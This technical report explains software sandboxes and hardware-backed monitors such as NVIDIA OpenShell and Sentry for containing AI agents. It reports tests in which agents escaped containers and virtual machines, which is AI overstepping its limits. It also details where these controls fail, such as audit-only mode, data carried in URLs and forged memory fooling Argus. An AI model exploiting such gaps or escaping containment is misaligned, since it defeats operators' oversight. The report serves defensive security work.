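# Hardware-Backed Containment and Software Sandboxing for AI Systems: What Speed and Isolation Can Guarantee

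## What does it mean to contain an AI system in software or in hardware?

Containing an AI system means limiting what it can do to other computers and to people, whatever its model outputs. Training shapes how a model tends to behave, and engineers design containment for cases where that training has failed. Most of the systems at issue are AI agents, which are models connected to software that lets them run code, use tools and call outside services. An agent's code runs on a host, meaning a computer and its operating system. A software sandbox is an environment in which the host's own software restricts what that code can do. Hardware-backed containment depends on hardware or firmware that the host's operating system cannot change.

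The question became pressing in 2026 because agents escaped test environments and entered outside systems without permission. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that NVIDIA gave these incidents as a reason for building a new safety platform, which the company announced that September. The platform includes Sentry, a watchdog on separate hardware that NVIDIA says can contain an agent within milliseconds.

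### From the model's output to the network

Suppose an agent working on a company's sales figures sends the file `report.csv` to a server on the internet. The user may have asked for this, or it may be a leak. The file passes through several layers of the computer on its way to the server, and each layer is a place to check the transfer.

A language model cannot open a file or a network connection itself. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured text request, and other software runs the operation and returns the result. Here the request names a tool, such as a command shell, and includes the upload command as its argument. Software that reads the request can refuse it before the command runs. But this check depends on how much the text reveals, and a request to run `cleanup.py` gives no sign that the script uploads a file.

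The agent software that receives the request is often called a harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It sends the conversation to the model, runs any tool call in the reply, appends the output and queries the model again, until the model replies with a message for the user instead of another tool call. A harness can ask the user for approval before running a command, or run the command in a sandbox. Codex's sandbox covers only its built-in shell tool. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting outside tools to an agent, have to enforce their own limits, so the same upload might be checked when the agent uses the shell but not when it uses an added tool. A sandbox on the user's machine also has no effect on tools that run elsewhere, such as Anthropic's web search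 and code execution tools, which run on Anthropic's servers.

The environment that executes the program can also perform the check. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents on Macs, distinguishes isolation by the operating system from isolation by a managed language runtime, such as those for WebAssembly and Java. Such a runtime can give a tool access to one working folder and nothing else, and the upload then fails if `report.csv` is outside that folder.

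If the command does run, it becomes a process (a running program), which has no direct access to the disk or the network card. It must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages memory, files and devices for every program on the machine. A request to the kernel is a system call. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this interface the main checkpoint of a security framework for agents, since even a highly autonomous agent needs system calls to reach files, open connections and start processes. Small programs in the kernel intercept each call, look up which file or connection it concerns and compare the operation with a policy. The upload could appear as a `read` from the file followed by a `sendto` on a socket, the kernel's handle for a network connection, or as a single `sendfile` call, which copies straight from file to socket and so needs permission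 to read the file and write to the socket. Linux also has near-duplicate calls such as `open` and `openat`, and a policy that covers only one of them misses files opened with the other.

Permissions for single calls do not settle the matter. An agent that may read a confidential file and may also write to an outside connection can recite the one into the other, so a fixed policy has to forbid one of the two from the start. Lu and colleagues avoid this by adding time to the rule:

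Read ∈ P(file, Agent, t) ⇒ □ ¬Write ∈ P(socket, Agent)

P(x, Agent) is the permissions that the agent holds on x, t is the moment of reading, and □ means "at all future states". The agent may use the network until it reads the sensitive file, after which it may not send. This rule would stop the leak of `report.csv`, but it would also stop an agent that had read the file for good reasons and then needed the network for something else.

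The kernel also provides containers, which are groups of processes. It gives each group a restricted view of the machine, with its own files, process list and network, and caps the resources the group can use. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) states that any sandbox, including a container, is effective only if all relevant effects pass through it. Containers on one machine share one kernel, so a bug in that kernel threatens all of them.

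To avoid relying on a shared kernel, an operator can give the agent a virtual machine with its own kernel. The hypervisor is the software layer that runs virtual machines and uses processor features to keep them apart. The guest's kernel now handles the system call for the upload, but the data still has to cross from the guest to the host. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that puts its check at this crossing. It runs each job in a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts in the low hundreds of milliseconds, and the guest gets only the channels the host has chosen. A proxy on the host, a program that relays traffic, also keeps the real passwords and keys. The virtual machine holds a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value only for named servers, so an agent that sent the placeholder to another server would not reveal the real value.

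The hypervisor runs on a physical machine, and each device in that machine has firmware. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines firmware as software that provides low-level control of a device's specific hardware. An ordinary network card sends the host's packets out over the cable. A DPU (data processing unit) is a separate processor on the network card that handles traffic and can run security software apart from the host; NVIDIA sells DPUs under the name BlueField. A DPU could drop the packets that carry `report.csv` even after the agent had taken over the host's kernel. However, it can inspect less than the harness could, because encryption hides the content of most web traffic. The DPU can read only addresses and volumes unless it ends the encrypted connection itself and opens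 a second one to the server. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a proxy on the DPU that does this.

After the file passes the card, a firewall or proxy on the organisation's network can apply one more rule. The coarsest rules list permitted servers. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a Linux sandbox for agent code, argues for rules at the level of the HTTP method and path, which would let an agent download from a site but not upload to it. After that, only the receiving server can refuse the file, and the agent's owner seldom controls that server.

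### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base of a security guarantee is every component that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. Moving the check down the path changes both the trusted computing base and what the check can read.

| Where the check sits | What it can read | What must work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | The tool request, in words | The harness and the host's kernel; every tool must pass the check |
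| System call | The operation, the file, the connection | The monitor, the host's kernel, the processor |
| Edge of a virtual machine | Data that leaves the guest | The hypervisor, the host software around it, the processor |
| DPU | Network traffic, in clear only if the DPU ends the encryption | The DPU's hardware, firmware and software; no other route out may exist |
| Proxy or firewall on the network | The same as the DPU | That device; no other route out may exist |

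A smaller trusted base leaves fewer places for a mistake, but every design has to trust some components. Lu and colleagues assume that their monitor and the hardware under it have no vulnerabilities, and concede that no such software or hardware exists in practice. Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose *Guillotine*, a hypervisor that could contain a dangerous AI model. Their trusted base includes the hypervisor, its special chips, the physical fail-safes and the detector that assesses the model's behaviour, and they treat the human administrators as partially trusted.

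### Four meanings of "hardware-backed"

The label "hardware-backed" covers arrangements with quite different trusted computing bases. It often refers to processor features that a hypervisor uses. Many processors have a special execution mode for hypervisors and support memory tables that let the hypervisor control which parts of physical memory each guest can reach. If a guest tries to read memory outside its share, the processor blocks the attempt. But software fills in the tables, and on many Linux machines the hypervisor is part of the host's kernel. Such a virtual machine is hardware-backed in a limited sense, because the host's operating system can change the enforcement even though the guest's cannot.

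"Hardware-backed" can also mean a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the processor protects from everything outside it. As Bartock and colleagues explain, a TEE lets a cloud customer process secret data on the provider's computers without exposing the data to the provider's administrators, privileged software or debuggers. Some TEEs enclose a whole virtual machine and encrypt its memory with a key unique to that machine, so the customer does not have to trust the hypervisor.

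Containing an AI system means protecting the host from an untrusted workload, which is the reverse of what a TEE does. An agent inside a TEE can hide its memory from the host, including memory that would be useful for monitoring, and the TEE by itself doesn't limit what the agent sends out. Lu and colleagues rate the security of containers in a TEE as "Highest" and that of ordinary virtual machines as "High". The higher rating matters little for containing an agent, because the virtual machine already isolates the agent and the TEE adds protection for the agent against the host. A TEE does help when it holds part of the control system, and Lu and colleagues mention credential management as a possible use.

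A third arrangement puts the monitor on a separate processor. Sentry, for example, runs on a BlueField-4 DPU on the machine's only path to the AI model, so it can observe the agent's requests without relying on the host to report them. The *Guillotine* proposal goes further and gives the supervising software its own processor cores and its own memory, to which the cores that run the model have no physical connection.

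The crudest form is a physical disconnect. At the level Mickens and colleagues call "offline", the machine powers down all its cores, and switches disconnect the network and power cables, which staff can later reconnect. Two harsher levels damage the cables or destroy the equipment. A disconnect does not depend on reading any packet correctly, but it halts every workload on the machine, including harmless ones.

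### Attestation

A monitor on a distant machine is useful only if its operator knows that the right software is running there. Attestation provides signed evidence of what is running. In the procedure that Bartock and colleagues describe, each component computes a cryptographic hash of the next one at start-up before handing over control. The hash is a short value that changes if any part of the code changes. The chain begins at a root of trust, a small module, often in read-only memory, that everyone has to trust without proof. A security chip stores the hashes, and a remote service compares the signed values with a list of approved ones. A TEE can produce similar evidence about the code inside it. In *Guillotine*, a control terminal loads the model only after verifying the chips and the hypervisor through attestation.

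The evidence identifies the software but does not show that it works well. Even when a valid report shows that a certain version of a monitor started this morning, that version may have a flaw, its policy may permit the wrong servers, or an attack may have altered the program in memory after the measurement. Some systems keep measuring while the machine runs, which reduces the last of these risks. Keeping the root of trust in unchangeable memory helps protect it from tampering but also prevents its maker from patching it.

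### Prevention, and detection with response

Inline enforcement holds an action until it is allowed or refused. If a proxy holds the connection to the server and then refuses it, no part of `report.csv` leaves. Out-of-band monitoring observes from outside the monitored system, usually during or after the action. A monitor that uses memory introspection reads the host's memory from outside to identify active processes, files and connections. If it finds that a process has opened both `report.csv` and an outside connection, it can raise an alarm that leads to the agent's quarantine, but quarantine cannot recover data the process has already sent.

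A single DPU can both prevent actions and detect them. *Vera BlueField-4 STX*, an outside description of an NVIDIA product, lists functions that intercept file and network traffic and can enforce a policy on it. It also lists a function that inspects host memory and reports to an external security platform, which then has to act. A control on separate hardware is therefore not necessarily preventive, and a software filter on system calls can also block actions. Prevention delays even permitted actions, because each one has to wait until the control approves it.

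### Independence, speed and correctness

A containment system is independent of the host if it keeps working after the agent has escaped its sandbox or taken over the operating system. OpenShell, the software runtime that NVIDIA pairs with Sentry, is less independent. NVIDIA says OpenShell denies access by default and enforces its policy outside the agent's process, where the model's output cannot influence it. But OpenShell runs on the same host as the agent, so an agent that controls the host's kernel could interfere with it.

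Speed here means containment latency, the time from the first forbidden act to the moment the agent can have no further effect. It includes the time needed to notice the act, decide how to respond, and cut a connection.

Correctness means stopping forbidden acts and letting permitted ones through, and neither independence nor speed provides it. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, a German news report on Sentry, leaves open whether the system can reliably recognise all unwanted activity and says much depends on how operators configure their policies. Mickens and colleagues deliberately set this problem aside by treating the detector as a black box whose verdicts their hypervisor carries out. A tamper-proof DPU that responded instantly would still pass `report.csv` to a thief whose server was on the permitted list. If the user had asked for the upload but the policy left that server out,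 the same DPU would make a false stop, an automatic block of an agent doing permitted work, and the packets could look the same in both cases.

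## What do software sandboxes stop, and where do they fail?

Every software sandbox lets the agent's code reach some part of the host, because code that could reach nothing could do no useful work. Sandboxes differ in how much they expose. A container exposes most of the kernel through a filter, while a microVM exposes little more than a few emulated devices. An agent escapes by exploiting a flaw or misconfiguration in something it can reach.

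### Namespaces and system-call filters

Containers are a very common sandbox for agents, and Linux builds them from separate features. Namespaces restrict a process's view of the machine so that it has no way to name anything outside the container, but they do little to limit which system calls it can make. Seccomp, another kernel feature, limits these by running a short filter program on every system call, which allows the call, refuses it or hands it to another program to decide. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* lists the calls that OpenShell blocks for every agent, including those that attach new file systems, read another process's memory or load modules into the kernel.

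A seccomp filter receives a system call's number and raw arguments. If an argument is a file name, the filter receives only the memory address where the process keeps that name. Looking up the name is risky because another thread in the same process can replace it after the check and before the kernel reads it. *Sandlock* avoids this race by leaving rules about file paths out of its system-call checks. Filters work better for banning whole kinds of calls than for protecting particular files.

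An agent in a container shares the host's kernel and can escape through several kinds of failure. The operator may have given the container too much access, such as administrator privileges or control of the service that manages every container on the machine. There may also be a bug in the container runtime, the program that sets up the container, or in a kernel call that the filter permits. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which considers container separation generally too weak to rely on as the only boundary. The centre recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove privileges that the workload does not need.

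### Landlock file rules

Landlock is a security module in the Linux kernel that restricts which files a process can open. Before the agent's code starts, the sandbox gives the kernel a list of paths that the code may read or write. The kernel then denies the code, and every process it starts, access to any other files. The kernel applies the rule to the file it opens, so swapping the name after a check does not bypass the rule. Newer versions can also restrict TCP ports, the numbers that distinguish the services on a server.

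These rules depend on the kernel version. OpenShell won't start without the version of Landlock introduced in Linux 6.2, because earlier versions let a process empty a file it had no permission to write. OpenShell requires a basic set of Landlock rules, but by default it may skip some of the operator's additional file rules if it can't apply them, and log a serious warning. NVIDIA advises operators who need every rule to change this setting so that the sandbox refuses to start instead of skipping rules.

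*Sandlock* combines Landlock with seccomp and can give each stage of a task different limits. One stage might read a private file without network access, while the next has network access but receives only what the first passes to it. This helps with the agent that may both read `report.csv` and send data out, because no single stage has both permissions. But the sandbox does not inspect what passes between stages, so a compromised first stage could still pass on the private data. In a small test covering file access, network destinations and resource limits, *Sandlock* enforced the policy in all ten checks, but none involved an attacker trying to get around it.

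NVIDIA's marketing page *Which AI agent sandbox enforces kernel-level isolation instead of just container-level?* (2026) claims that techniques for escaping containers cannot bypass Landlock and seccomp. This is true of some escapes. If a configuration mistake lets a process out of its namespaces, its Landlock rules still apply because they belong to the process, not the container. But the host kernel enforces both mechanisms, as the page itself states, so an agent that takes control of the kernel can switch them off along with the container's other limits.

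### A kernel that runs as a program

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the agent and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program, without the privileges of the real one. It intercepts the agent's system calls and handles them itself, and it makes a narrower set of calls to the host when it needs something. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, runs its agents inside gVisor so that a malicious command cannot reach other containers or the host. gVisor's central component happens to have the name Sentry, but it has no connection with NVIDIA's watchdog.

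The agent still shares the host's kernel, though only indirectly. To escape, it would normally have to exploit a bug to take over gVisor, then find a second flaw in the host's kernel that gVisor's own system calls can reach. Bugs in gVisor do occur, and *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) cites earlier research on vulnerabilities in gVisor's network code. gVisor also has to imitate Linux closely, and software that relies on unusual details of system calls may run slowly or fail.

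### MicroVMs

An agent that takes over the kernel of its virtual machine is still inside that machine, called the guest. The guest reaches the outside through virtual devices. With virtio, a widely used standard for such devices, the guest sends a packet by placing it in memory shared with a program on the host and signaling that program, which processes the packet and replies. Each device needs code on the host to serve it, and a bug in that code can let the agent escape.

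Ordinary virtual machines often imitate many devices, including screens and old hardware that an agent does not need. Firecracker, a program designed for short cloud jobs, imitates only a few. *Tracekit Box* uses Firecracker for its microVMs. To escape, an agent has to find a flaw in Firecracker or in KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that operates the processor's virtualisation features. The virtual machine also shares the processor and memory chips with other workloads, and information can leak through them even if the agent never escapes.

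KVM relies on the processor to keep the guest out of the host's memory, so a microVM is partly a hardware control. Even a container needs the processor to stop ordinary programs from overwriting the kernel. Software and hardware containment therefore differ by degree, and an operator can change how much a sandbox relies on hardware by changing a setting. According to NVIDIA's developer guide, OpenShell can create its sandboxes with Docker, with Podman, on a Kubernetes cluster or as microVMs, and applies the same rules for files, processes and networks in each case. The same policy can depend on a shared kernel in one installation and on a hypervisor in another.

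Abdollahi and colleagues go further with Airlock, a prototype that puts OpenShell's enforcement software in a second virtual machine. The processor protects that machine's memory from both the agent and the host.

### OpenShell permits one request and refuses another

In announcing its safety platform, NVIDIA (2026) compared enforcement outside the agent to the web browser, which made the web safer when it stopped trusting the code in web pages. Abdollahi and colleagues describe four main components of OpenShell:

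- The gateway takes policies and passwords from the user.
- A supervisor for each agent makes the decisions and opens the real connections.
- A small program called the broker runs beside the agent in the sandbox and forwards its network calls to the supervisor.
- The compute driver sets up the sandbox and blocks every network route out of it except the channel to the supervisor.

NVIDIA's tutorial *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy* shows these parts in use. It uses `curl`, a command-line program for web requests, in place of an agent. The sandbox starts with no network rules, and the first attempt to contact GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, fails. The operator then adds a rule that lets `curl` make read-only requests to GitHub's programming interface on port 443.

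Next, `curl` sends a `GET` request for a line of text. Seccomp traps the network call, and the broker forwards it to the supervisor. The supervisor checks the destination, port and calling program against the policy. It identifies the program partly by a hash of its file, so an agent cannot replace `curl` with another program and keep the permission. The request is encrypted, so the supervisor decrypts it by presenting a certificate that the sandbox trusts, then reads the method. The policy allows `GET`, so the supervisor forwards the request and returns GitHub's response.

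The same program then sends a `POST` request to the same server to create an issue in a project. The connection passes the check as before, because the program and the destination have not changed. But the supervisor also reads the method, and the rule does not allow `POST`. The supervisor returns an error and logs the method, the path and the reason, and GitHub never receives the request. The agent cannot avoid the supervisor by ignoring its proxy settings, because a Docker sandbox in OpenShell has no network connection of its own.

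The outcome depends on two settings in the rule. If the operator had not told OpenShell to inspect individual requests, the supervisor would have allowed any method to an approved destination. If the operator had turned on inspection but left the enforcement mode at its default, `audit`, the supervisor would have logged the violation and forwarded the `POST` anyway. NVIDIA recommends starting in `audit` mode to find out whether the rules fit the agent's work and then switching to `enforce`, but if the operator forgets to switch, the supervisor will keep logging forbidden requests without blocking them.

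The supervisor also needs protection. In June 2026, NVIDIA's guide still described a supervisor that ran inside every sandbox and started the agent as a restricted process, but later NVIDIA documentation puts the supervisor outside. Abdollahi and colleagues argue that controls of this kind are only as strong as the isolation between the supervisor and the agent, since an agent that takes over the supervisor can bypass the policy and alter the logs.

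### Inline rules have no reaction time

The refused `POST` never took effect, so there was no reaction time to measure. The same holds for any inline rule. A check that takes a minute is as safe as one that takes a microsecond, and the only difference is that permitted requests wait longer.

A refusal blocks only a single action, so the agent keeps running and can try something else. Actions that the rule doesn't cover also go through. For example, a `GET` request can carry stolen data in its URL, and the tutorial's read-only rule would let the agent send that request to GitHub.

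Published figures for the cost to permitted work come from different machines and workloads, so they give only a rough comparison.

| Sandbox | Start-up time | Cost while running | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock and seccomp | About 6 ms for a trivial command, of which the sandbox adds 5 | Database throughput unchanged; supervised network round trip of 55 µs, up from 20 µs | *Sandlock*, one workstation with Linux 6.18, May 2026 |
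| Docker container | About 44 times as long as the row above | Database throughput about a quarter lower; network round trip unchanged | *Sandlock*, same workstation |
| gVisor | About 200 ms | 2–5 ms more per new TCP connection; 20–40% overhead on sequential file reads | Start-up as listed by *Sandlock*; the rest from *Caging the Agents*, agents on Kubernetes, March 2026 |
| Firecracker | About 100 ms, or low hundreds of ms | – | As listed by *Sandlock* and *Tracekit Box* |

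The start-up times for gVisor and Firecracker are weaker evidence than the others because *Sandlock* lists them in a comparison of tools, but its own experiments cover only Sandlock, Docker and the bare machine. Its start-up measurements are medians of 20 runs after a warm-up. Start-up time matters most for an agent that opens a new sandbox for every command, which may happen dozens of times a minute. An agent that stays in one sandbox for an hour waits for start-up only once.

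While an agent runs, calls to the model usually take much longer than the sandbox's checks. *Caging the Agents* compares gVisor's overhead of a few milliseconds per connection with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model takes to reply. When Abdollahi and colleagues ran OpenShell on 12 agent tasks, six times each, a task took 85.7 seconds on average, and calls to the model accounted for more than 70 per cent of that. Running the enforcement software in a separate protected virtual machine lengthened work on the local machine by 33 per cent, but the whole task by only 7 per cent.

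Results for different kinds of work varied widely around these averages. In the same prototype, the data transfer rate between the agent and the supervisor fell by 51 to 70 per cent. Small writes that had to reach the disk before the program could continue took two and a half times as long. An agent that mostly waits for a model would hardly be affected, but one that moves large amounts of data or constantly saves small changes could slow down noticeably. The tests ran on a development board that only approximates the intended hardware. They compared Airlock with ordinary OpenShell, not with an unprotected agent, so they do not show how much delay OpenShell itself adds.

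Stricter guarantees can add longer waits. Airlock has an optional audit log that holds each new encrypted web connection until an outside service has recorded it. This added 259 milliseconds per connection, or 3.8 seconds per task. Human approval can take far longer. When an agent requests a destination that is not in the policy, OpenShell blocks the connection and shows the request to an operator, and the agent can't reach that destination until someone approves it. Approval widens the policy for the life of that sandbox, so an operator who approves requests quickly to keep work moving gradually weakens the barrier.

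### Escapes in 2026

An inline rule can stop an agent's action only if the action has to pass through it. Sandboxes are meant to ensure this, but tests in 2026 showed that capable models can break out of them. Marchand and colleagues found that the strongest models in their original tests escaped from deliberately weakened containers in about half of their attempts. They also found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, escaped at least once in each of the 18 scenarios in their SandboxEscapeBench benchmark. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber escaped from an ordinary virtual machine three times but did not escape from Firecracker.

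The Trail of Bits result is a count from one developer's machine, so it gives no success rate. The count also slightly overstates the agent's success, because the first of the three attempts crashed the host before the agent had read the file that would have proved its escape. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quoted the company's conclusion and added that using a virtual machine for this purpose "won't work". This claim is broader than the evidence supports, since Firecracker also runs virtual machines.

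Defenders of software sandboxes can reply that many of the tested setups were badly configured or out of date. SandboxEscapeBench planted every weakness on purpose, told the models to escape and ran no intrusion detection. The UK AI Security Institute's summary, *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, notes that every successful breakout in the original tests exploited a vulnerability that was already public. The easier scenarios involved configuration mistakes, which a careful operator can avoid, and the harder ones involved known bugs, which an operator can patch. The benchmark also left out escapes from hypervisors. In the Trail of Bits test, the host ran an older version of Linux with its protections against processor flaws switched off.

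This reply explains many of the escapes, but it does not restore people's earlier confidence in ordinary sandboxes. AISI points out that the same configuration mistakes easily arise in developer tools and hastily built test systems. While Marchand and colleagues were building the benchmark, models found four unintended routes out, two of them through default login details in the surrounding virtual machine. Trail of Bits' third escape came after the tester had updated the virtual machine's software and removed the features he did not need. That time the agent relied mostly on previously unreported flaws.

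Firecracker did better, which fits the argument for offering a guest fewer devices, but the evidence is limited. The agent still froze the host through kernel bugs that Linux developers had already fixed, and the tester thought the agent might have escaped with more time. In the container tests, Marchand and colleagues found that success rose steadily as they let models generate more text, and many attempts cost only about a dollar. Trail of Bits therefore recommends limiting how long an agent can run, giving it a fresh environment for each use, and choosing a virtual machine with few devices.

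## How does a monitor on a separate processor watch and stop an agent?

An agent that takes over the host's kernel can switch off every sandbox the kernel enforces. A monitor on a separate processor can keep working, because the agent would have to break into a second computer to disable it. NVIDIA's Sentry is a set of security programs that run on such a processor, the BlueField-4 data processing unit (DPU). DOCA Tower checks the agent's network traffic, and DOCA Argus reads the host's memory. A related program, DOCA Vault, checks access to files. DOCA is NVIDIA's software kit for its DPUs.

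### The path to the model

Help Net Security's *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (2026) describes how NVIDIA divides the work. Vera Rubin systems run the AI models, Vera CPUs run the agents and their tools inside OpenShell, and BlueField-4 data processing units (DPUs) run Sentry. NVIDIA places the DPU on the only path from the agent's machine to the model, so every request to the model passes through it.

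Sentry can read more from this position than a firewall that handles only the agent's outside traffic. The harness gets its tool requests from the model's replies, so a proxy on this path can read the text of a shell command before the harness runs it. The proxy can also halt the agent by withholding the replies, which leaves the harness with no new commands to run, although any script the harness had already started would keep running.

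This control is complete only if the agent has no other way to reach a model. *Data protection becomes the foremost strategic priority*, an overview by WWT, which integrates NVIDIA's products, describes racks in which GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between chips, without crossing a DPU. NVIDIA's design puts agents on separate CPU trays, so their requests to the GPUs have to cross the network. But an agent could keep working without the DPU if it managed to run a small model on its own CPU.

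### DOCA Tower checks the traffic

Tower uses Envoy, an open-source program that relays network traffic. It is a transparent proxy, so the agent's software needs no proxy settings. The software addresses its request to the model's server as usual, and the request reaches Tower first. A request passes through these steps:

1. The agent's software opens an encrypted connection to the model's server, and the DPU directs it to Tower.
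2. Tower ends the encryption, as OpenShell's supervisor does, and reads the request in clear.
3. Tower evaluates the request against rules for Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source rules engine.
4. If the rules allow the request, Tower forwards it to the server. If they don't, Tower refuses it and the server never receives it.
5. The reply returns through Tower, which can inspect it too.

NVIDIA lists the decryption and the OPA rules in a summary at the top of its technical post, and it labels that summary as AI-generated and possibly incomplete.

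OPA keeps the rules separate from the program that applies them. A proxy sends OPA a structured description of the request, and OPA returns a decision. A rule might allow a request if the sender is the sales-figures agent and the destination is the company's own model server. According to Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries*, Sentry can also verify identity and apply access policies to data, tools, programming interfaces and services.

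Slides from Netdev, a Linux networking conference, show the same arrangement outside Sentry, for tools that an agent reaches through MCP. A proxy on the DPU decrypts requests, checks the client's credentials and rejects invalid requests before they reach the tool's server. It forwards valid requests unencrypted, so the design puts the servers on an isolated network.

Fixed rules work well for checking details such as the sender, destination and method, but they are poor at judging what a long prompt means. For this, Sentry can use specialised AI models that classify the agent's messages and look for drift from its expected behaviour. Hardwareluxx describes these models as a supplement to the rules. A classifier can run inline or out of band, but only an inline one can stop a message before it takes effect.

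### DOCA Argus reads the host's memory

A network packet carries addresses and ports but not the name of the program that sent it. Argus can supply that name through memory introspection. Argus is older than Sentry, and NVIDIA's *DOCA Documentation v3.0.0* already describes it as a service that passively inspects the host and reports new processes and the hashes of running programs.

Linux keeps a record in memory for every process. The record contains the process's number and state, and it points to other records, including a table of open files and connections. A monitor that can find the first record can follow these pointers and reconstruct what the machine is doing. However, the raw memory is a run of unlabeled bytes, and the position of each field changes between kernel versions.

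According to NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, Argus identifies the host's kernel version and applies a matching map of the memory layout and the location of the kernel's structures. Argus normally generates this map itself, but if that fails, an administrator can build one from the kernel's debugging information. Without a matching map, Argus reports an error because it can't interpret the memory it reads.

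Argus then reads selected structures by direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read the host's memory without the host's processor running any code for it. Network cards routinely use DMA to deliver packets, but Argus needs much wider access, so it runs with full privileges on the DPU. The administrator also has to set the host's IOMMU, the hardware that limits which memory a device can reach, to a pass-through mode. Argus puts no monitoring program on the host, so an agent there has none to kill.

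Argus identifies the processes, threads, loaded libraries, open files and network connections from the bytes it reads. A policy engine then discards activity that matches no rule and reports the rest as events or alerts. Events, such as a new process, are recorded for information, while alerts indicate a threat or another problem that needs investigation or a response. High-severity alerts include a hidden process, a cleared command history and a reverse shell, which is a command prompt that takes its input from a remote machine. Argus scans memory repeatedly, with a delay that operators can set, so it may detect a change only after it has happened.

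Argus also checks which programs run. Containers that start from the same image should run the same software, so Argus compares the executables and libraries in use with those in the original image. This check suits a service with a fixed job better than an agent that writes its own code. If the agent compiles and runs a new program, Argus raises a "Foreign Binary Executed" alert, even if the task required the program. The alert does not apply when the agent writes a script such as `cleanup.py` and runs it with the image's own copy of Python, because the executable is the expected one. Another alert covers original programs that run with unexpected arguments, but it needs a description of the expected arguments.

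Argus by itself only detects. The guide describes events, alerts, logs and telemetry (a stream of records sent to other systems), but no action that blocks a connection or stops a process. Telemetry is off until an operator turns it on.

### DOCA Vault checks file access

Vault decides on a file request before the host gets the data. It works with DOCA SNAP, a program that makes storage on the network look like a local drive. The host's operating system uses its ordinary drivers, and the requests go to the DPU, where Vault can refuse them. An overview of the DOCA security software by NVIDIA explains that Vault combines each request with information from Argus about the process behind it. The policy then applies to three facts:

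(process, file, action), where the action is, for example, OPEN, READ or WRITE

An operator could let only the reporting program read `report.csv`, which would block even a shell that the same agent had started. Vault can also prevent unauthorised file creation and restrict which programs run. WWT recommends trying the restriction on programs with ones stored on a remote file share. The host would then have to fetch each program through the DPU, so it could not start any that Vault blocked.

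Vault controls only files that pass through the DPU, and it cannot take back the contents of `report.csv` once the agent has them in memory. NVIDIA claims that Vault keeps enforcing its policy even if an attacker takes over the host's operating system. Vault could still refuse requests, but it relies on Argus to identify the process making them. An attacker who controlled the kernel might alter the memory that Argus reads so that an unapproved program looks like an approved one, and Vault would then allow its requests.

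### From an unknown program to quarantine

Suppose the sales-figures agent has escaped from OpenShell's sandbox. It compiles a small program called `sync`, which is not in the container's original image, and runs it inside the container. `sync` opens an encrypted connection to an unfamiliar server and tries to send `report.csv`.

The model's reply containing the compile command passes through Tower before `sync` exists, so Tower could block it with a rule or classifier. But coding agents routinely compile programs, so a policy that allowed normal work would probably let the reply through.

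When `sync` starts, the kernel adds a record for it. On a later scan, Argus finds the record, detects that the program was not in the original image and raises "Foreign Binary Executed" at high severity. The alert includes the program's path, arguments and hash. When `sync` connects to the server, Argus also reports "Network Connection Created", with the addresses and ports at both ends. This message is only an event, since most connections are harmless. If `sync` took its input from the remote server, Argus would also raise "Reverse Shell Detected". NVIDIA documents these messages in the Argus guide.

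Meanwhile, the packets from `sync` have reached the DPU. If the policy permits only listed servers and this one is not listed, Tower refuses the request and the file stays on the machine, regardless of what Argus has found. If the server is listed, Tower needs another reason to refuse the request. According to the summary of NVIDIA's post, Sentry can combine network traffic with information about the running software, such as container hashes and lists of approved components. A rule using this information could refuse the request because `sync` is not on the approved list. However, Argus has to identify `sync` before Tower lets the request through, or some or all of the file could leave first.

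The final step is quarantine. Hardwareluxx reports that Sentry can respond to a violation by blocking access or cutting the agent's communication. WWT describes a way to do this in which an operator, after a detection, can have OVS-DOCA, the program that controls the card's built-in network switch, stop network activity. If the block covered all the agent's traffic, `sync` could send nothing more through the card and the agent would get no new replies from its model. `sync` might keep running on the host's CPU, where it could still alter local files.

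The vaguest part of this account is how an alert leads to a quarantine. The Argus guide leaves the response to other software and suggests that external security platforms combine the alerts with their own analysis. NVIDIA's overview of DOCA describes GPU systems that analyse the telemetry and can change the policies on the DPU. WWT writes only that OVS-DOCA "can be programmed" to stop traffic. None of the three documents specifies which alert triggers a quarantine or how an operator releases an agent quarantined by mistake. If quarantine happens within milliseconds, as NVIDIA claims, a person would have no time to decide.

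People can also order a stop. Help Net Security reports NVIDIA's claim that an integration with ServiceNow, which makes business software, lets a company revoke an agent's access across software and hardware within seconds.

### What runs in silicon

Much of Sentry is ordinary software on another processor, although NVIDIA often describes this enforcement as "in silicon", which suggests fixed circuits. The BlueField-4 card is itself a substantial computer, with 64 Arm processor cores, 128 GB of memory and 512 GB of storage, according to WWT. Argus runs entirely on those cores, while the network switch applies its rules in hardware once OVS-DOCA has set them.

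| Component | How it runs | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Argus | Software on the DPU's cores | Nothing by itself |
| Tower | Envoy-based proxy software on the DPU | Requests and replies that pass through it |
| AI classifiers | Trained models, inline or out of band | Messages, if they run inline |
| Vault | A software service on the DPU; NVIDIA describes its enforcement as in silicon | Requests for files that pass through the DPU |
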